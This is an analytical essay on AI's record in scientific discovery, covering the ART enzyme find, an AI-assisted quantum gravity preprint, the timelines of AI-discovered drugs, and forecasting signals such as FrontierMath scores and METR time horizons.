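Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes a search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The CRISPR-like system turned up in a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next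 to an odd enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

This partly answers the worry about penicillin. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that ordinary software sorts sequences by features people choose beforehand, so it misses sequences that are unusual in other ways. Claude found something nobody had told it to look for. But it was reading a database, where checking again takes almost no effort, while someone would have to repeat a ruined experiment.

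Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeated stretches of DNA. Anthropic's scientists tested it in the company's laboratory and found that the row produces separate short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The scientists haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or uses the RNAs, and they don't know what the system is for.

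The Financial Express headline *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours* goes well beyond the evidence, since no experiment has shown ART editing anything. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang praised the work as an example of how AI agents can contribute to discovery. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, also considers the advance to be how much the AI did on its own.

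Its novelty came into question almost at once. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described such an enzyme in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene and propose that the three parts belong together.

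Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told elDiarioAR that his group had identified the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). In his view they are nothing like CRISPR. He had used Claude extensively and given it thesis drafts, emails and shared laboratory folders. He suspects that either his data helped the model or Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered the search towards them, and he thinks the second is more likely. He says he has no proof that Claude took anything from his files.

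Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Rodríguez Mestre's group found the RNAs in data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude found for itself. Two searches of the same public data could easily have reached the same answer independently. Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude recognises the repeats while reading the DNA. The transcripts fit this explanation but can't rule out an influence from training.

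By either account, at least one specialist expected the result because he already had it. ART would probably count if a forecast required a result new to the published literature, but not if it required one that no expert knew. The second rule is nearly impossible to apply, since a judge would have to search other people's unpublished drafts. The first is workable, but under it AI will get credit for some discoveries that people were about to announce.

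Anthropic's earlier work on binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, has stronger laboratory evidence. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude designed binders that worked for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that some bound several times more tightly than the best published ones. Protein engineers used to take months to design a binder for each target, but they already had specialised programs for the task, so this is a gain in speed and quality rather than a new idea.

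### A theory of gravity without a quick test

In some parts of physics, nobody can run the experiments needed to test a theory. Quantum gravity is the search for a theory that describes gravity by the rules of quantum mechanics, as physicists already do for the other forces. The standard methods give infinite answers when applied to gravity. Quantum gravity's effects should become strong only at energies roughly a thousand trillion times higher than the largest particle accelerator can reach, so experiments have barely helped physicists choose between the candidate theories.

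On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on a new theory of gravity, written in extensive collaboration with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) summarises its claims. The theory describes gravity in space without matter and is supposed to give finite answers where the usual calculations give infinities. At low energies it reduces to Einstein's equations. It also reproduces the formula for the entropy of a black hole (roughly, how many hidden arrangements would look the same from outside), including a known correction.

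The project used about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI supplied the computing power. At the $50 per million tokens that Willison used for the Navier–Stokes agents, the project's tokens would cost at most $20,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the perseverance behind the work. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, pointed to problems he blamed on the AI. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of string theory, called the project a "publicity stunt" and sees a risk of junk science when nobody supervises AI closely enough.

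All three have some stake. Altman's company made the model, Oppenheim has proposed a rival theory in which gravity isn't quantum, and Woit has spent two decades attacking physicists for theories they can't test. Oppenheim's objection is the most useful because other specialists can check the specific errors he alleges. If the calculations contain a serious mistake, they may find it within weeks or months.

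Even if the calculations are right, physicists still won't know whether the theory describes the world. Every serious candidate theory has to recover Einstein's equations. String theory and loop quantum gravity, the two best-known approaches, also reproduce the formula for black-hole entropy in some cases, and nobody has ever measured that entropy. The results a new theory should reproduce are also in the literature available to a model, so matching them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting something unknown. A forecaster can reasonably give a date by which critics might refute the preprint, but not one by which an experiment will confirm it.

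Peer review is a poor substitute for experimental testing. AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, writes research papers with no human help. IO+ reports that in an independent evaluation, 42 percent of its experiments failed because of coding errors, yet one AI-written manuscript scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's reviewers could have asked for the code, but reviewers of a theory of quantum gravity have only the argument to assess.

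### Whether AI has changed a paradigm

One sceptical assessment in August 2026 was that AI had made no paradigm-changing discovery in science. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularised "paradigm" in 1962 as a name for the theories, methods and model solutions that researchers in a field take for granted. In Kuhn's view, most science fills in details within a paradigm, and occasionally a discovery such as relativity replaces it.

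The laboratory cases fit the assessment. Molecule.one's reactions give chemists more methods without changing anyone's view of chemistry, and Co-Scientist assembled its answer from parts that were already published. The quantum gravity preprint would change a paradigm if it were right, but nobody can say whether it is.

AlphaFold is the hardest case for the sceptics. It changed how biologists work, since many now look up a predicted shape before they plan an experiment, but not what they believe about why proteins fold. It relies on the decades-old idea that a protein's sequence determines its shape, and it predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. Kuhn counted methods and instruments as part of a paradigm, so the sceptics' assessment is arguably wrong by his broad definition, though it is right if only a new theory counts.

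Jedlička argues that AI is already a significant participant in discovery, and that people's role can shrink to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. But he considers it an open question whether this amounts to a paradigm shift in how scientists organise research. That shift could happen without any single discovery on the scale of relativity, if agents did most of the ordinary work.

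The absence of such a discovery is also weak evidence about AI's ability, because people rarely make one either. Suppose science produces one every five years, and that AI has done a tenth of all research for the past two years. Even if AI were exactly as good as people, the expected number of paradigm-changing discoveries from it would be

0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.04

and the chance of seeing none would be about 96 percent. The inputs are guesses, but AI's share of research would have to be far larger, or the period far longer, before a blank record meant much.

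Recognition also takes time. Biologists first noticed the odd repeats of CRISPR in 1987. In 2007 they showed what the repeats were for, and in 2012 they turned the system into a tool for cutting chosen DNA. If ART followed the same timetable, people would learn its function in 2046. AI may shorten that wait considerably, but a forecast of a *recognised* paradigm change by 2030 depends heavily on discoveries already made.

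## The record in medicine, and the years that trials take

Doctors can't adopt a new drug until trials show that it works in patients, which takes about ten years from the first dose in a person. AI has shortened the work before that dose but has had little visible effect on those ten years. A medical counterpart of move 37 may therefore already exist without anyone being able to identify it yet.

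### From a target to an approved drug

Most drug projects begin with a target, usually a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then test it in cells and animals. Trials in people have three phases. Phase I checks safety and looks for a suitable dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether to approve the drug.

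| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4.5 years | Companies rarely report it | Most of the work |
| Animal tests | 1 year | Companies rarely report it | Some, by predicting harmful effects earlier |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | Recruitment and the choice of dose |
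| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | Recruitment, but not the time a treatment needs to work |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 92% | Preparing the documents |

The times for the first two steps come from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. Those for the later steps come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* and cover 2011 to 2020. The success rates, from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, cover 2014 to 2023. Multiplying them gives

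0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067

so about one in 15 drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market. Phase II has the lowest success rate of the four steps.

Drugmakers say that AI has already sped up the first step. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*, Novartis puts the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate at 18 to 24 months, down from three years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks each, and now needs three rounds of four weeks, which cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, but several large firms report gains of a similar size. Even so, the steps in the table add up to 16 years. Halving the time before Phase I would save less than three years, and eliminating it would still leave more than ten.

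Trials have recently been taking longer. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the path from the first trial to approval took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, and enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes the delays to slow enrolment, longer trials and idle time between them. IQVIA runs trials for drugmakers and sells services to fix such delays, but its explanation is plausible. A drug approved in 2025 after ten years entered trials around 2015, so the ten-year figure is weak evidence of what today's AI might do.

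### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

An AI-discovered drug is usually one for which AI found the target, the molecule or both, but definitions vary. A widely cited count by Jayatunga and colleagues also includes vaccines and old drugs for which AI found a new use. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that some companies use the label when AI only helped to find a first promising molecule, and others when AI drove the whole search. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) explains that the FDA keeps no official list because its approval records don't classify drugs by whether anyone used AI to discover them.

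Whether the FDA has approved an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition. On September 23, 2026, it approved lirafugratinib for some patients with bile duct cancer, according to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*. Relay Therapeutics discovered the molecule with a platform that combines laboratory experiments and computation, including machine-learning models that learn from each round of design. Under a loose definition, this can count as the first approval. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, still lists no approved AI-discovered drug.

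According to the tracker, zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Takeda tested it in nearly 3,000 patients, and about 70 percent had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a separate Phase III trial, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, an approved rival.

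That headline calls the pill "AI-designed", which is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using software from Schrödinger that simulates the physics of how molecules interact and adds some machine learning. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, says in Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* that people didn't hear about the drug because the company wasn't calling its methods AI. Approval wouldn't make zasocitinib a move 37 breakthrough, because it is a better molecule for a target that specialists already knew worked from Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein.

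Several other AI candidates have failed or stalled. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy and a programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested it would not work well. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of Google DeepMind to design drugs, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet tested a drug in people.

### Rentosertib

The most promising candidate for a move 37 breakthrough in medicine is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within three to four years, and existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it.

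Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) credits AI with both the target and the molecule. One program identified the protein TNIK as a likely driver of the scarring. Another generated molecules to block it, which, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, had to form a bond at one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in another. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for animal safety tests. Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial, says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If so, rentosertib would meet the test of surprise better than zasocitinib does, though Xu is not a neutral judge.

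The Phase IIa trial, a small, early form of Phase II, enrolled 71 adults at 21 sites in China. The investigators randomly assigned them in about equal numbers to take 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Most patients tolerated the drug, but a few had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

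The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. A gap of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it lasted. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average a lot. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

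The next trial, Phase III, should settle the matter. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks with either the drug or a placebo. The main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year.

Xu expects the path from the start of Phase III to approval to take three to four years under favourable conditions. Three years looks too short, because the public trial registry lists October 30, 2029 as the estimated date of the last main measurement. Approval in China in 2030 is therefore realistic if all goes well. Approval in the United States would presumably take longer, since the only US trial of the drug for this disease so far is a small Phase IIa study.

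### Success rates in Phases I and II

Rentosertib is one of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026. Researchers have tried several times to work out whether such drugs do better than others. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises Jayatunga and colleagues' count, which runs to the end of 2023. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. Heffernan cites the Phase I figure for the 129 drugs, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a recent Phase II figure.

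| Group of AI drugs | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga's count, to the end of 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Small companies, latest three years | 75% | About the same as similar companies without AI |
| The 129 drugs, to March 2026 | 77.8% | No figure |
| AI-native companies, November 2026 | No figure | 45%, against 29% industrywide |

The Phase I results look good, but how good depends on the comparison. Norstella's average Phase I success rate for all drugs is 47 percent, while the FDA's guide for patients gives a figure of about 70 percent. Norstella also found that the rate has fallen from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent. Roland's comparison is the most useful because it matches AI companies with others of the same kind and size in the same years. It still shows a substantial advantage for AI, though the group of drugs is small.

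AI-discovered drugs show little sign of an advantage in Phase II. If they had the ordinary 28 percent chance of success, at least four out of ten would pass about 30 percent of the time. The 45 percent figure also comes from limited data. Many of the results come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to announce a success than a failure.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a reason for the difference between the phases. Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs it, and AI is good at designing molecules with the right properties. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials do so because they fit the wrong lock.

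A less flattering explanation is that AI companies have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. In Roland's data, most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, which is consistent with this objection. Both explanations could be true, and both predict the better success rates in Phase I and ordinary ones in Phase II seen so far.

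Phase II matters more to a forecaster than Phase I. Raising Phase I success from 47 to 75 percent, with everything else unchanged, would raise a new drug's chance of reaching the market from 6.7 to 10.6 percent. Doubling Phase II success to 56 percent would raise that chance to 13.3 percent. Such an increase in Phase II success would also be the first good evidence that AI can identify which targets matter in people.

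### A proven benefit in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI already improves medical care comes from breast screening, a much less dramatic use. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or screening with AI. The software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones.

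Radiologists using AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut their reading work by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The trial hasn't shown that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years to establish.

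This is a real benefit, and few drugs get a trial this large. But it isn't a move 37, because the software looks for the same tumours in the same images as radiologists do and has given them no new idea to use elsewhere. Forecasters who predict that AI will "transform medicine" might count the trial, so they should say whether doing a familiar task better is enough.

### When AI finds a drug and when people know it works

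A successful drug has two dates, one when somebody finds it and one when trials show that it works. For rentosertib, the first came no later than February 2023, when the FDA gave the drug a special status for rare diseases. The second is very unlikely to come before late 2029. In mathematics the gap can be a single day, as it was for the Riemann proof, which was certified the day after its release.

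People can recognise the first date only in hindsight, because on the day a company picks its molecule, nobody can tell whether it will be the one in 15 that reaches the market. If the 129 AI-enabled drugs had the usual 6.7 percent chance of approval, eight or nine would eventually win it, and one of those could be a breakthrough that AI has already made.

As with LEAP's Millennium question, forecasters who agree about AI can therefore give opposite answers. Suppose two of them expect AI to find an effective new treatment for Alzheimer's disease around 2029, and expect trials to take nine years. If asked for the chance of "an AI breakthrough in Alzheimer's by 2032", one might say 85 percent, thinking of the discovery, while the other might say 2 percent, thinking of the proof from trials. Brockman's October 2025 forecast that models would solve hard problems in medicine within a year was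 plausible if it meant discovery and close to impossible if it meant proof.

A question about the first date is also hard to resolve on time. One solution is to wait and backdate, for example by asking whether AI will find a drug by 2030 that regulators approve by 2042. The other is to ask about a milestone in between, such as a Phase II trial in which a drug with an AI-chosen target meets its main efficacy goal. This question can be resolved sooner, but some drugs that reach the milestone will fail in Phase III.

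### LEAP's forecasts of drug sales

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel forecast what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. Because the question is about sales, it concerns the second date. The median expert said 1.6 percent for 2027, 5 percent for 2030 and 25 percent for 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers for the first two years, but for 2040 they said 45 percent and the public said 15 percent. The superforecasters' higher forecast was unusual, because when they disagreed with experts they mostly expected less progress from AI. Among the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most optimistic quarter expected at least 50 percent in 2040 and the most pessimistic quarter expected 10 percent or less.

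LEAP panelists with high forecasts pointed to the Phase I results and expected AI to be a standard tool by 2040. Some noted that a few drugs make up much of all sales, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the share sharply. Those with low forecasts said that approval takes over ten years, that early AI drugs had fallen back to average in Phase II, and that drug companies are slow to change their methods. A few thought AI might mostly produce treatments for rare diseases, which would add little to total sales.

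One argument for a low number was that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III. Zasocitinib was in Phase III at the time, so this was true only if zasocitinib doesn't count as AI-discovered. Whether it counts could also decide much of the answer for 2030. The investment bank Jefferies has forecast that the market for psoriasis pills could exceed $5 billion a year by then, and zasocitinib may take a good part of it. A forecaster should work out how LEAP's staff are likely to classify the drug before thinking about AI progress in general.

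An AstraZeneca executive told CNA that the company already uses AI in every part of its work from discovery through development. If all drugmakers do the same, almost any drug approved in the late 2030s could count as AI-discovered under a broad definition. The superforecasters' 45 percent forecast for 2040 is then partly about how common AI tools will be, and it could come true without any breakthrough like move 37.

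### Whether the wait could be shorter

Some people expect AI to shorten trials as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that AI could substantially accelerate them. One way would be to replace some trials with simulation. Bristol Myers Squibb already runs simulations built on its trial data to decide which molecules to advance. Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year.

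These examples involve choosing between molecules or doses. A simulation that replaced Phase II would have to predict whether a drug helps patients, but for many diseases scientists don't know which proteins cause the illness or how changing one affects the rest. DeepMind could check AlphaFold against known protein structures, while researchers would have to check simulated patients against results from real ones. The first convincing simulations will therefore probably be of diseases for which many drugs have already gone through trials.

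Better targets would mean fewer failed trials, though they wouldn't make any one trial shorter. At a 28 percent success rate, a company needs on average 3.6 drugs in Phase II for each one that passes, and at 56 percent it would need 1.8. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) argues that such improvements will come from brute force. New instruments can measure thousands of proteins in a blood sample, software can search the data for patterns, and robots can run experiments day and night, whether or not anyone understands the biology. Novartis says AI has already helped it find five targets for kidney disease.

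So far, though, the Phase II record doesn't show that targets have improved, and the industry has been crowding into familiar ones. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 programmes against each of the world's eight most popular targets and expects AI to make the crowding worse. Rentosertib's Phase III result will be informative because the drug's target is new, but the result will cover only one drug.

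Regulators can also act faster. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, finish clinical development about three years sooner. Lirafugratinib won approval on a trial of 116 patients with no comparison group, in which 46 percent responded to treatment. Emergency authorisation can be faster still. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020 and received US authorisation that December.

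That speed depended on the disease as well as the regulator, because so many people were catching Covid-19 that the trial could show a difference within months. A tumour's response to a drug also becomes visible fairly quickly, but a drug's effect on lung scarring takes longer to show. The last patient's treatment takes up the final 52 weeks of the roughly three years until rentosertib's last main measurement, which leaves about two years to find 320 patients. AI might shorten those two years by searching medical records for suitable people. It can't shorten the 52 weeks unless researchers find an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the result, and showing that it does would take more trials.

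People close to the trials expect moderate gains. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count of 129 drugs, expects many more AI drugs to enter trials but doesn't think regulators will approve them any sooner. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, thinks that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight, and hopes that 12 percent of drugs entering trials will win approval instead of 8 percent. At that pace, a project that started today would not reach patients until late 2034.

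## Which signs came before the breakthroughs

Mathematics is the best field for testing early signs, because AI has already made breakthroughs there and people published measurements for more than a year beforehand. The first major result was the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on May 20, 2026. A sign's lead time is how long before that date an outsider could have seen it.

| Sign | Date | Lead time |
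|---|---|---|
| METR shows that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 7 months | March 2025 | 14 months |
| The best model scores about 40% on FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 4.5 months |
| AI proves a small Erdős problem | January 4, 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Mathematicians use an AI's proof in place of their own | Early 2026 | A few months |
| A model can complete tasks of about 12 hours | February 2026 | 3 months |
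| Daniel Litt calls an AI proof "reasonably interesting" | Spring 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Cost per result falls | No published series | Unknown |

Each lead time was a little under four months longer when measured to the Navier–Stokes announcement, the first solution of a Millennium Prize Problem by AI. All these figures come from one field and from signs picked in hindsight. A measure that rose before this breakthrough may also rise in fields where no breakthrough follows.

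### FrontierMath scores

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics questions with known but unpublished answers. When Epoch introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

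Todd, who forecasts for LEAP, admits to misreading the early scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, though it looks tiny, because the questions vary in difficulty. A weak model can solve only the few easiest ones, and each improvement brings a larger batch within reach, until only the few hardest remain. So even if ability improves steadily, the score climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

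To compare steps at different heights, divide the share of questions solved by the share unsolved. This gives the odds of solving a question.

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2/98 = 0.020 | 4/96 = 0.042 | 2.0 times |
| 10% to 20% | 10/90 = 0.111 | 20/80 = 0.250 | 2.3 times |
| 10% to 12% | 10/90 = 0.111 | 12/88 = 0.136 | 1.2 times |

AI models' odds of solving a FrontierMath problem doubled about five times between November 2024 and the end of 2025, or once every 2.7 months. Continuing at that pace would have brought them to a score of 94 percent around the start of 2027, while a straight line through the percentages would have reached it in August 2027. Models reached it earlier, in September 2026, because the odds had begun to double about every two months.

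FrontierMath scores can mislead in two ways. First, the questions have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such questions and having a new insight. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it might be wider in other fields. Second, the scores become uninformative near the top. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier, but by then the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

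A high score in one field doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index.

### Small open problems

Solving a previously unsolved problem is a more direct sign of a coming breakthrough than a benchmark score. In mathematics, though, the two signs gave about the same amount of warning, because GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 728 within days of AI reaching 40 percent on FrontierMath.

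The number of Erdős problems solved by AI also gave a false alarm in October 2025, when OpenAI's staff mistook old solutions for new ones. A forecaster who believed them would have been right to expect progress, but the evidence was wrong. The success rate on problems of similar difficulty is a better sign than the number solved.

AI has begun to solve small problems in theoretical physics. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two of them. If physics followed the same timetable as mathematics, a major theoretical result would come around March 2027, but a single precedent is weak evidence for any date. Both problems were also solved by calculation, so they are little help in predicting how AI will do at experiments.

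### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against the time people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

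The doubling time is

months elapsed / log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months. That is 4.2 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025. On November 20, 2026, METR put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Going from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) takes 2.6 doublings, so AI would get there in September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and around June 2028 if it doubles every 7 months.

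The horizon gave the longest warning of any sign in mathematics, but also the vaguest, since nobody could have used a trend in software tasks to date a mathematical breakthrough. The measurements are also noisy. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a doubling time since o1 of 4.8 months at the low end and 2.1 months at the high end. The range is wide partly because too few tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail. In its February 2026 progress report, METR called even its expanded task set nearly saturated.

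The figures also move in jumps. METR publishes a second, stricter time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record on this measure was 1.5 hours on April 20 and 3.1 hours on May 8. The increase came from adding one model, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so it doesn't show that AI abilities doubled in 18 days.

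In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them all, mistakes are rarely penalized, and no other people or agents are involved. Witkin also argues that the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that horizons in real work are much shorter and that the gap is growing.

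OpenAI's own numbers support Naam on the size of the gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 percent horizon of about three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But the success rate on those tasks was 23 percent in March, so agents are improving quickly at real work too.

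Witkin's objection matters less for mathematics than for other fields. A proof is self-contained, a computer can check it, and a failed attempt does no damage, so METR's tasks are much more like mathematical problems than like a month of work in a chemistry laboratory.

### Experts, take-up and cost

Experts were better judges of finished results than of the future. The president of the Clay Institute played down AI's prospects only 15 months before an AI solved a Millennium problem. Experts' verdicts on particular proofs were more useful, though they gave only a few months' warning. Terence Tao and Daniel Litt both said precisely what was good about an AI's proof and what was still missing, and their praise grew warmer from January to May. The strongest reactions came late, such as Scott Aaronson's view of the recent proofs, which Mowshowitz summed up in *AI #196* at the end of November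 by quoting one expletive four times.

Adoption in later work is the best evidence that a result matters, but it usually comes too late to help a forecaster. In the one early case, which was small, the mathematicians working on eigenweights preferred a model's proof of something they had already proved. Wider use of AI is easier to count. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to AI's growing role in mathematics papers, and Quanta Magazine reported in November that about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI. That figure can mislead, because the contribution may be a paper's main idea or only its literature search.

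Cost per result should be total spending, including the failures, divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $100, one solved problem costs $5,000 at a 2 percent success rate and $1,000 at 10 percent. Those are roughly the rates on Erdős problems in January and in OpenAI's October release, respectively. Stewart, summarising an Epoch report, says the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

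Companies mostly publish what a success cost and leave out the failures, so outsiders can't tell when the cost per result began to fall. A rising cost isn't always a bad sign, because it can reflect a harder problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than Claude's bound on the zeta zeros because the problem was much harder.

### Models that the public cannot see

None of these signs reliably covers unreleased models, because most public scores are for released ones. The unit distance proof, the bound on the zeta zeros and the Navier–Stokes proof all came from models that the companies had not released.

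METR got rare access to Anthropic's research, which it investigated for 11 weeks before publishing a report on November 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied three internal models, whose training ended between July and October. With these included, Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that the acceleration shows up only when people count the internal models. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace hadn't changed.

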